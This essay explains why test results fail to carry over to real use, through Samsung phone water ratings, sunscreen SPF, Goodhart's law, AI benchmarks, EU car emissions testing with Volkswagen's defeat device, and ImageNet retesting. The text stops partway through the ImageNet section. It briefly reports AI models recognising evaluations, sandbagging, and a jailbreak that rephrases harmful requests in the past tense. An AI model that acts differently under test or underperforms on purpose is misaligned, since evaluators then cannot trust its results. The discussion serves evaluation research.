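# When test results are trusted outside the conditions they were measured in

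## What a test result covers and how relying on it distorts it

A test result describes how particular systems performed with particular inputs and users over a particular period. The regulators, hospital managers, car buyers and software companies who act on it usually need to know how the system will behave where they mean to use it. Often the result applies there well enough to be useful. Sometimes it does not, even though the testers did everything properly, as with mobile phones in swimming pools.

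Samsung's Australian advertisements applied a sound fresh-water test result to pools and the sea. Samsung gives many of its Galaxy phones the top water grade it uses, an 8 under the international standard IEC 60529. In the test, according to Samsung's support page *Galaxy Phone Water Resistance* (last updated in April 2026), the phone lies still in 1.5 metres of fresh water for 30 minutes. The same page tells owners to keep their phones out of salt water, pool water and soapy water, and warns that resistance weakens with wear. Between March 2016 and October 2018, Samsung's Australian company ran nine advertisements that presented seven Galaxy models with this grade as suitable for pools and the sea. More than 3.1 million of these phones were sold in Australia, according to the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. Samsung acknowledged that the charging port might well corrode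 and stop working after exposure to pool or sea water, and in June 2022, the ACCC records, the Federal Court ordered the company to pay A$14 million. The rating itself stood, and a statement reproduced by EFTM (2022), an Australian technology site, limited the case to corrosion when someone charged a phone with pool or sea water still in the port, not water resistance in general.

### Scope, context and validity

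The *evidence scope* of a result is the systems, inputs, users, settings and period that the test sampled. In this case, the test sampled phones lying still in fresh water, 1.5 metres down, for half an hour. The *deployment context* is the conditions in which people will actually use the system, including the other people and tools around it, such as a beach, a surfer and a charger at home. The two always differ in some way, and a *scope mismatch* is a difference that changes the result. Salt changed the result for the charging port, but the colour of the tank would not have. Buyers and regulators want *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. A test result provides assurance only if there is also some reason to think that there is no scope mismatch.

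Researchers who run experiments divide the same problem into kinds of validity. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, defines an analysis as having *internal validity* if it is valid for the study samples and *external validity* if it is valid for a broader population. Assigning people to treatments at random secures only internal validity; external validity depends on how those people came to be in the study. Other writers consider more than the population. *External Validity* (2015) quotes the methodologists Campbell and Stanley, who asked in 1963 to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. It also derives a "transport formula" for recalculating a result for a new population.

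*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) argues that neither randomised nor observational studies can guarantee results that will hold in other settings, mostly because the same treatment has different effects on different units. If a drug helped everyone equally, it would hardly matter who had been in the trial. The practical advice is to run the study in several settings whose units have different characteristics, since agreement across them is some evidence that the next setting will agree too.

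*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. It matters most where nobody can observe the quality directly. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, typically stands for something abstract such as "reasoning". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses four stages of measurement from Wallach and colleagues: the loose background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. If any stage fails, there is no good reason to treat the score as a measure of the concept. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common failures. A test may cover only part of the ability, perhaps the part that AI happens to make easy, or the score may rise for reasons unrelated to the ability, such as fluent and wordy prose.

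Gaps of this sort are common in AI. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that Bean and colleagues found that more than half of the benchmarks they reviewed used a contested definition of the concept being measured, or no definition, and that slightly under half had no justification or evidence of construct validity. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that reviewers documented such weaknesses in 445 language-model benchmarks. These figures don't support the conclusion in *The Benchmark Trap* that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, because a benchmark without a justification may still measure its target, even though nobody has shown that it does.

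*When benchmark inferences do not compose* discusses why two well-supported inferences do not automatically support the conclusion drawn from combining them. Evidence may link test scores to reasoning, and separate evidence may link reasoning to success in some job. But if the correlation is 0.7 at each step, the correlation between score and job success can be anywhere from just below zero to one. To infer job success from scores, someone has to either check that link directly or give a reason why reasoning accounts for all of it.

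### What can differ between test and use

The most obvious difference between a test and real use is in the inputs. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, *distribution shift*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An average score on mostly American questions would be accurate for that mix but would greatly overstate the models' accuracy for a user in Ethiopia asking about local culture.

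People also use products differently from the laboratories that test them, and for sunscreen the effect can be estimated. The sun protection factor, or SPF, compares the ultraviolet dose that reddens protected skin with the dose that reddens bare skin. Laboratories apply 2 milligrams per square centimetre and spread it carefully with a gloved finger. Diffey (2026), in *A proposal for simplifying the labelling of sunscreens*, takes 1 milligram as typical of real use and describes the spreading as haphazard. According to *Physical Determinants of Vitamin D Photosynthesis*, Danes on holiday in Egypt applied 0.79 milligrams on average, and an SPF 50 product at 0.75 milligrams gives a real factor of about 20. Differences in the amount applied can even reverse a ranking. In Diffey's model of a tropical beach holiday, SPF 30 at 1.4 milligrams protects slightly better than SPF 50 at 1 milligram,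 and people do put on more of a product that feels pleasant. The label still gives some information about order, because in the same model SPF 15 allows more sunburn than SPF 30 when every product is applied at the same thickness. Diffey calls the labelled figure meaningless as a guide to the protection users get, which seems too harsh, although the figure does lose most of its meaning as a quantity.

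The AI counterpart of the gloved finger is the *harness*, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and limits. A model with a web browser and an hour of computing time may manage tasks that it fails in a single short reply. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting it held in July, lists as one of the field's weak points that safety evaluations run on a fraction of the computing power available in real deployment. This mismatch makes the test understate what the system can do. A buyer would welcome the extra ability, but the error is dangerous when the test is meant to show whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

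Often the test also measures a *proxy outcome*, a result that is easier to measure than the one that matters and stands in for it, as an exam mark stands in for understanding. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments of generative AI in education, healthcare and software engineering and repeatedly finds this substitution, along with aggregate scores that hide how results are distributed. The cases show that the pattern occurs in all three fields, but not how often, because they are not a random sample of all deployments.

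A test result can also stop applying over time. A phone's seals wear, and an AI developer may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. People can change too. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* uses the term "temporal collapse" for the mistake of treating short-term or AI-assisted performance as a lasting ability. For example, a student's success at solving equations with an AI assistant shows little about how they will do without one on an exam next month.

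The last difference is that a system may behave differently because it is being tested, which hardly arises for phones or sunscreen. Some AI models can recognise a test, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. Adding realistic inputs is not enough in that case, because the test also measures the model's reaction to being tested.

No list of differences between test conditions and other settings can be complete, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers who publish a result state the population, task, organisational setting and AI implementation for which they expect it to hold. They should also state what further evidence would justify extending it. Readers can then treat the finding from one study as information about the configuration tested.

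### Goodhart's law

The mismatches above can arise even when nobody is chasing a high score. Holidaymakers, for example, spread sunscreen thinly whether or not the manufacturer cares about its SPF. Once contracts, licences or headlines depend on a score, people select systems by that score and work to raise it, which adds a second source of error.

Companies and regulators already attach considerable importance to AI benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. They also note that under the European Union's AI Act, regulators use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models to classify as posing systemic risk. Misaligned incentives and gaming are among the recurring complaints in the about 110 publications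 they reviewed. The review is useful for identifying what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to how often these problems occur because it included only publications whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks.

The general principle is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a pattern found in past data is apt to break down when someone starts to use it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social indicators, and added that using them in decisions corrupts the processes they are meant to monitor. These sayings do not explain why measures fail in this way. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, which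 often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest measurements selects for high noise as well as high quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. When a hundred models are tested, the one with the highest score is usually a good model that was also lucky with the questions.

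*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range where anyone had checked its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that give readings that are too low when wind speeds exceed their design tolerance, so the link between reading and damage changes where the damage is worst. Similarly, a benchmark that tracked usefulness among models scoring 30 to 60% may stop tracking it among models scoring above 90%.

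In the *causal* variant, someone intervenes on the measure in a way that changes or bypasses its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades does not teach them anything by doing so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to AI, in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. A system that learns to favour length will then produce longer answers of the same quality, and a grader that also favours length will give them higher scores.

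*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A vendor does much the same by learning which questions will decide a contract and tuning the product to them. The other party may even be the system being tested. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside because its models were too weak for such strategies. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

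### A worked example

A small model shows how much of the damage comes from selection alone. Let each system's score be

Score = D + B,

where D is its performance in deployment and B is a component that counts only on the test, such as familiarity with the question format. Let D and B be independent, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An average system then scores 0 and delivers 0, and a system with D = 1 is better than about 84% of its rivals. B favours no one in particular. Nobody is cheating.

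A buyer tests ten systems and takes the one with the highest score. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, and the winner's score averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. To find what the winner delivers, the buyer needs the share of the score's variance that comes from D:

expected D = score × variance of D ÷ (variance of D + variance of B).

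That share is one half here, so the winner delivers about 1.09. The table repeats this calculation for more candidates and for a test that matches deployment less well, where B has variance 4 and D accounts for a fifth of the variance.

| Systems compared | Variance of B | Winner's average score | Winner's average D | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
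| 10 | 4 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

Selection helps in every row, since a system picked at random would deliver 0. A buyer who compares a hundred systems gets a better one than a buyer who compares ten. But the overstatement grows with both the number of candidates and the variance of B. A poorer test also leads the buyer to a worse system. The system chosen from a hundred would deliver 2.51 with no B, but it delivers less than half of that when B has variance 4, even though its score is the highest in the table.

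This is regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental variant and say that nobody can avoid it, while *Embedded Agency* says it seems the easiest to beat, using Bayesian reasoning. Both remarks fit this example. The gap between score and delivery is unavoidable, but a buyer who knows both variances can predict delivery by halving the score in the first two rows and dividing it by five in the others. However, scores alone give only the total variance, and splitting it into D and B requires measuring systems in deployment.

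The conclusion that more selection always helps also depends on the bell-shaped curve, in which extreme values are very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is merely useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Rare but huge values of B can make a wider search produce a worse choice. Suppose that B is 0 for most systems, but that one system in a hundred, on average, has seen the answers in advance and gains 20 points. The highest scorer among ten systems then delivers about 1.39. The highest scorer among a hundred delivers about 1.09, because the larger field probably contains a system that saw the answers, and that system wins whatever its D.

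So far B has depended on luck, but developers can also raise it deliberately. Suppose that four weeks of engineering raise D by 1 point, while one week spent on the test's format raises B by 1 point. In four weeks, a developer can add 1 point to the score by improving the product or 4 points by preparing for the test. If the score decides sales, preparing for the test is the obvious choice.

The effect on the buyer depends on how many developers prepare for the test. Suppose that, among the hundred systems from the table's second row, with B at variance 1, ten developers add 4 points to B while the other ninety do nothing. The winner almost always comes from the ten, so the buyer tests a hundred systems but gets roughly the best of ten. The winner's score averages about 6.2, and it delivers about 1.1. A buyer who halves the score, as the original variances justified, still expects too much,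 at 3.1. If all hundred developers prepare for the test instead, every score rises by 4 and the order stays the same. The winner then scores 7.55 and still delivers 1.77. Inflation that all the systems share can therefore leave the ranking intact, but it makes the scores themselves misleading. The buyer also gets a worse product than was possible, because the winner would have delivered 2.77 if all hundred developers had spent their four weeks on the product.

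In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the buyer's reward has produced a cobra effect. A larger test of the same design would not help, because the preparation works on every question in that format. The buyer has to change how much effort D takes relative to B, for instance by keeping the questions secret or by testing in conditions so close to deployment that preparing for the test means improving the product.

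### The evaluation gap in AI

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the problem that a general-purpose AI system's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. More than a hundred experts contributed to their report, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its figures for what AI can do are out of date, but its account of the gap goes out of date more slowly because it concerns how tests relate to use.

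Part of the gap is a failure of construct validity. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer through shortcuts even if they lack the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Models may also have trained on the test questions. This *data contamination* is a B component in the sense of the worked example. Most developers neither track nor disclose it, so outsiders cannot estimate its size.

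Another part appears only when people use the system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. D fell without a matching drop in the score because the benchmark did not cover the behaviour that changed. No one had selected on the benchmark or trained for it.

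Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. Models trained to refuse a harmful request sometimes complied when the user put the same request in the past tense. A test set without past-tense requests would have missed this failure, and adding them would still leave other rewordings untested.

A test can overstate or understate a model's abilities, depending on what the tester is looking for. Bengio and colleagues say that tests in controlled settings often overstate practical usefulness. They worry that tests for dangerous capabilities understate what a model can do, because results vary with the prompts and examples the tester chooses, and a model that fails one version of a task may succeed at another. A high score on a hacking test is therefore stronger evidence that a model can hack than a low score is that it cannot.

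## Car emissions: laboratory tests and driving on the road

In Europe, a car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) figures come from a laboratory test. A driver follows a set pattern of speeds while the wheels turn on rollers, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Manufacturers need the results for *type approval*, the permission to sell a model. Regulators chose laboratory testing because wind, slopes and traffic make road results hard to compare. For many years the pattern was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which covered 11 kilometres at an average of 33 km/h. Regulators last amended it in the 1990s. The Committee on Climate Change (2015), which advises the British government, noted that manufacturers carried out most of the tests themselves and that nobody officially rechecked the results on the road.

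The NEDC was not originally designed to measure fuel use or CO2, but governments found more and more uses for its figures. A 1999 directive put them on showroom labels, and many countries based car taxes on them. In 2009 the European Union required new cars to average 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015 and 95 grams by 2021, with penalties for missing the targets. The annual fall in official emissions then increased from about 1% to about 3%, and manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

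### The gap from 2001 to 2017

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official CO2 figures with estimates based on the fuel drivers actually used. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so fuel records are enough to estimate emissions. The gap is the difference between real and official emissions, as a percentage of the official value. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The gap grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 40% for cars from 2016, and was 39% for cars from 2017.

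Their yearly estimates for the average new car in the EU, shown below, use one of those sources, the German website Spritmonitor.de, where drivers log their mileage and fuel.

| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
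| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

(The gaps come from the rounded emissions in the other columns.)

Official emissions fell by 30% over the period, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10%.

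Each source has weaknesses. People who log every tank of fuel may not drive like everyone else, although the website's results agree with those of the German Mobility Panel, a survey designed to represent the population. Fuel-card records come mostly from company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel and spend more time at motorway speeds. In 2017 the gap was 42% for company cars and 36% for private cars. The combined figure assumes that the market is split equally between the two. Magazine tests cover few cars and often use demanding routes. The official value is also uncertain for some cars, because the researchers had to match each car to an approved model. The choice of matching data could move a year's average by up to 5 percentage points.

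The growth of the gap is better established than its exact size. An earlier edition, ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), put the gap at 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used only Spritmonitor data and put it at 4% in 2001 and 37% in 2016. All three versions show a rise of a little over 30 percentage points.

### How lawful tolerances widened the gap

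According to ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015), the gap grew for every driving style, so drivers did not cause the growth. Even when driven by people who described their driving as economical, 2014 cars emitted 29% more than the official value. Dividing by smaller official values does not explain the growth either. If the difference had stayed at its 2001 level of 15 grams, the gap would have reached only 12% by 2014.

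Most of the growth in the gap came from how manufacturers prepared and ran the tests. The ICCT and a consultancy, Element Energy, attributed about a quarter of the 2014 gap to the measurement of *road load*, the force that resists a moving car, and more than half to laboratory tolerances. About a tenth came from technologies such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel in the test than on the road.

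A car on laboratory rollers meets no wind and does not have to move its own weight, so the laboratory has to set the rollers to resist the wheels as a real road would. This resistance, called the road load, is measured on a test track, where a driver warms up the car, accelerates to a high speed, shifts into neutral and lets the car coast. Kadijk and Ligterink (2012), in *Road load determination of passenger cars*, give the example of a 1,700 kg car that takes 8.35 seconds to slow from 125 to 115 km/h. Its kinetic energy, ½ × mass × speed², falls by 0.158 megajoules, so the resistance absorbs about 18.9 kilowatts. If the car took 10% longer to slow down, the calculated resistance would be about 17.1 kilowatts. The rollers would then resist less, and the engine would burn less fuel in the laboratory.

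Manufacturers could lawfully make a car coast for longer by choosing hard tyres with little tread, aligning the wheels for low friction and picking a smooth track. The rules required runs in opposite directions, but did not stop both from going downhill. Tyre pressure also matters, because a soft tyre flexes more and wastes energy. In figures collected by Fontaras (2017), a pressure 0.3 bar too low raises rolling resistance by 6%, and a pressure 1 bar too low raises it by 30%. A French survey found that 35% of cars had tyres more than 0.5 bar below the recommended pressure.

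Warmth also lowers fuel use, because oil flows more easily and tyres roll with less resistance. Manufacturers ran most coast-down tests in summer temperatures of 25 to 35 °C, although they had to correct the result to standard conditions. The laboratory test could start between 20 and 30 °C, and most started at about 25 °C. About 14 °C is more typical of a European spring or autumn, and starting below 20 °C instead of at 25 °C can raise fuel use by 6%. Technicians could also charge the car's battery fully beforehand, so the engine used less fuel to generate electricity during the 20-minute test. The NEDC had no correction for the charge the battery lost.

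Kadijk and Ligterink, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured the effect of these choices by testing ordinary cars, most of them from a rental fleet. The road load of six recent models was on average 37% higher than the manufacturers' figures. For two older models the difference was only 19%, which suggests that manufacturers had learned to use the tolerances more fully. In the laboratory, five of the recent cars emitted 12% more CO2 than declared with the manufacturers' own road-load settings, and 23% more with realistic ones. The sample was small, but TNO (2016) later found a similar pattern, with emissions 20 g/km above the declared values when it followed the official laboratory procedure.

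Each of these choices might change the result by only a few per cent, but their effects combined. Preparing the car this way improved the test result without improving the car, which resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In a later regulation, the European Union (2018) accepted that a test needs some tolerance but said that manufacturers should not exploit it.

The timing also suggests that the targets affected the gap. It grew faster after the EU set them, jumped when manufacturers redesigned models, and levelled off after manufacturers met the 2015 target. However, Tietge and colleagues list other possible reasons for the plateau, including falling diesel sales and manufacturers having used up the available tolerances.

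### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's deception worked differently and concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on laboratory rollers. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a *defeat device*, in this case software that weakened the cars' emission controls in normal use. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

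The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings made a test easy to recognise, because a car on rollers turns its wheels while the steering wheel hardly moves, and its speed follows a published pattern. When the readings fitted a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise it weakened them, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

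A manufacturer that used hard tyres changed the test conditions, but the car responded to them as it would have anywhere. Another laboratory could reveal the advantage by testing an ordinary car, as TNO did. But repeating the official NOx test on an ordinary Volkswagen would have produced another clean result, because the software would have recognised the test again. More careful laboratory work could not solve this problem, so someone had to measure the car in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The same problem arises with AI models that recognise tests.

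### A new laboratory test and a test on the road

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure, or WLTP, for new models from September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. Its speed pattern is based on 800,000 kilometres of recorded real driving. The WLTP also has tighter rules on vehicle weight, tyres and temperature, and corrects for battery charge (European Commission Scientific Advice Mechanism, 2016). In *From NEDC to WLTP*, Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues (2017) estimated that a typical combustion car's official CO2 value would be 21% higher under the new test.

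The new values were much closer to real driving. Díaz and colleagues estimate that, for cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% against NEDC values but only about 8% against WLTP values. From 2006, regulators in the United States based consumer fuel-economy figures on five driving cycles, including hot, cold and aggressive driving, and then applied a mathematical adjustment for the remaining difference from real driving. They kept the two original cycles for judging whether manufacturers met fuel-economy standards.

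The EU added an on-road test for NOx, called the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later, according to the *WLTP briefing paper* (2019) from ECG, a vehicle-logistics trade association. A tester attaches a portable analyser to the exhaust and drives in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway.

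A trip counts as a road test only if it meets written boundary conditions. Under the Euro 6 emission standard, normal conditions covered temperatures of 0 to 30 °C and altitudes up to 700 metres. An extended range covered −7 to 35 °C and up to 1,300 metres, but emissions measured there were divided by 1.6. The rules also allowed 2.1 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory, later reduced to 1.43 times.

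These limits exclude a good deal of driving. When TNO (2017) checked 252 trips, 168 met the general conditions on route and driving style. Further conditions ruled out close to 60% of those, leaving about 70. Manufacturers did not have to show that their cars were just as clean on the excluded trips, although the cars may have been.

### On-board monitoring and plug-in hybrids

The road test does not set a car's official CO2 value. To check that value, the EU has required new cars since 2021 to carry a monitor that records their lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages read the data during repairs, and inspectors have also read it since 2023, if the owner consents. Some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly.

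Díaz and colleagues analysed records from about 8 million cars. Among combustion cars, including non-plug-in hybrids, the average gap was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The 2023 figure is less certain because the data covered only 13% of that year's cars, compared with about 42% for 2021. The researchers weighted the results by registrations to correct for this. Without the weights, the 2023 gap would be 23%.

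Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reported that ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had dismissed earlier Spritmonitor estimates as "not fully representative" and called on-board monitoring the only official EU source. The association had a point, because Spritmonitor covers mostly private cars. But the official data showed a larger gap than Spritmonitor's estimate of 12% for 2023.

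The gap matters more to buyers because it varies between carmakers. It averaged 18 or 19% overall, but over the three years it was about 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault. Two cars with the same official value of 120 g/km would emit about 131 and 151 g/km on the road if each had its maker's average gap.

Plug-in hybrids have a far larger gap, mostly for a different reason. These cars can run on electricity from a charger or on fuel, so their official value depends on how often people are assumed to charge them. The regulation combines two measurements:

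official CO2 = U × CO2 using the charged battery + (1 − U) × CO2 after the battery runs down.

The *utility factor*, U, is the assumed share of distance that the car covers using the charged battery. Suppose a car emits nothing while using the charged battery and 150 g/km afterwards. If U is 80%, its official value is 30 g/km. If its owner drives only 30% of the distance on the charged battery, it emits 105 g/km, or 3.5 times as much. This error can occur even if both laboratory measurements are perfect, because it comes from an assumption about how the owner uses the car, which is not tested in the laboratory.

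According to Auto Express' *Real world car emissions and fuel economy are 20 worse advertised figures*, the European Commission found that plug-in hybrids typically emitted about 3.5 times their official values. Díaz and colleagues found that average emissions were 265% above the official value for cars registered in 2021 and 401% above it, or about five times as high, for those registered in 2023. Their method averages each car's percentage gap, so cars with very low official values count heavily. The 2023 sample also covers only 16% of that year's plug-in hybrids. These weaknesses make the exact multiple uncertain, but they are far too small to explain the gap. Adding plug-in hybrids raises the average gap across all cars with engines from 18% to 47%.

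The EU revised the utility factor in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, used on-board data from about 850,000 plug-in hybrids to calculate an updated curve for the electric share. Cars from 2021 to 2023 predate the revision, so their data can't be used to judge how well the revised formula works, but Peter Mock, the ICCT's European director, says the formula still does not estimate emissions accurately. The newmobility.news article *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) also reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

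### Does every boundary become the next target?

One objection to all these repairs is that manufacturers will optimise for the new conditions as they did for the old ones. Volkswagen's response to the scandal gives this some support. It updated the software in affected European diesel cars so that one of the main NOx controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The software did not need to detect a test, because a test was likely to stay within those limits. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the updated software was also a defeat device, since temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal in the EU.

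The change to WLTP also gave manufacturers an incentive to record high emissions in 2020. To set each manufacturer's 2021 target, regulators multiplied its average WLTP emissions in 2020 by the ratio of its old target to its average under the old test. A manufacturer whose cars exactly met its old target of 95 g/km would get a new target of 115 if they averaged 115 under WLTP, but 125 if they averaged 125. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, warned that raising WLTP results by 10 g/km would eliminate more than half of the fuel savings the rules were meant to bring by 2025. Inflated early values would also make the gap between test and road emissions look small at first. In Spritmonitor data, the gap grew from about 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2023, which could reflect this incentive, new ways of optimising the test, or both.

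Even so, the new test was a big improvement. The gap started from a much lower level and grew by about 4 points in those five years, compared with 16 points between 2009 and 2014 under the old test. In 2015, the ICCT predicted that WLTP would bring new loopholes and a gap of about 31% by 2025. The gap for combustion cars has so far stayed well below that, but the forecast included plug-in hybrids, and with them the measured gap is already larger than predicted.

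Manufacturers can more easily design cars to suit a test when much real driving falls outside its conditions and meeting them is cheap. Fitting hard tyres is cheap, while keeping NOx low on any ordinary trip between 0 and 30 °C requires emission controls that work on most journeys. The utility factor, which is the share of a plug-in hybrid's driving assumed to be electric, is easy to exploit because it rises with the car's electric range. A manufacturer can lower the official emissions value by fitting a larger battery, whether or not anyone charges it.

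On-board monitoring leaves the least room for such tactics, since the most direct way to improve the reading is to make customers' cars use less fuel. A manufacturer could still gain from inaccurate monitors or a selective sample of cars. The Euro 7 emission standard, which applies to new car models from 29 November 2026, should reduce the risk of selective sampling by requiring cars to transmit their data wirelessly. So far, manufacturers have had little reason to influence the readings, because their CO2 targets still depend on laboratory values. Under the current rules, the planned use of on-board data to adjust manufacturers' results would begin in 2030 at the earliest.

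## ImageNet: scores that fall on new data while rankings hold

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image-recognition software. In its best-known version, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. The model's accuracy is the share of photographs for which its choice matches the label. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries in an ImageNet competition by a wide margin and, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), started a "deep learning revolution".

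For years afterwards, researchers adjusted new models to score well on the same test photographs. Carmakers had exploited a fixed test in a similar way, so it was reasonable to suspect that ImageNet scores had risen faster than the models' ability to recognise objects.

### A second test set from the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making a new test set in the same way as the old one. They collected photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, and kept to a similar upload period. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then selected the photographs that showed a given object from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also included some of the original photographs, so the researchers could estimate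 how often workers selected those. They then chose ten new photographs per category, 10,000 in all, to match the original mix of selection frequencies.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows eight of the models, with their ranks among all those tested. The last, Fisher vectors, is a method that predates the 2012 breakthrough.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall (points) | Original rank | New rank |
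|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 11.9 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

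Recht and colleagues equate the best model's drop in accuracy on the new data with about five years of progress, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The largest changes in rank are among the top models, whose scores are so close that chance could easily reorder them.

### Why overfitting does not explain the fall

A model *overfits* a test set when its developers have tuned it to those particular items, so that it does better on them than on others of the same kind. To separate this from other causes, Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. In terms of accuracy, the split is:

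old score − new score = (old score − old population) + (old population − new population) + (new population − new score).

"Population" means a model's accuracy on all the photographs that a recipe could have produced. The three brackets measure the effects of overfitting, any difference between the two recipes, and luck in drawing the new photographs, in that order. With 10,000 photographs, luck accounts for at most about 1 percentage point, at 95% confidence.

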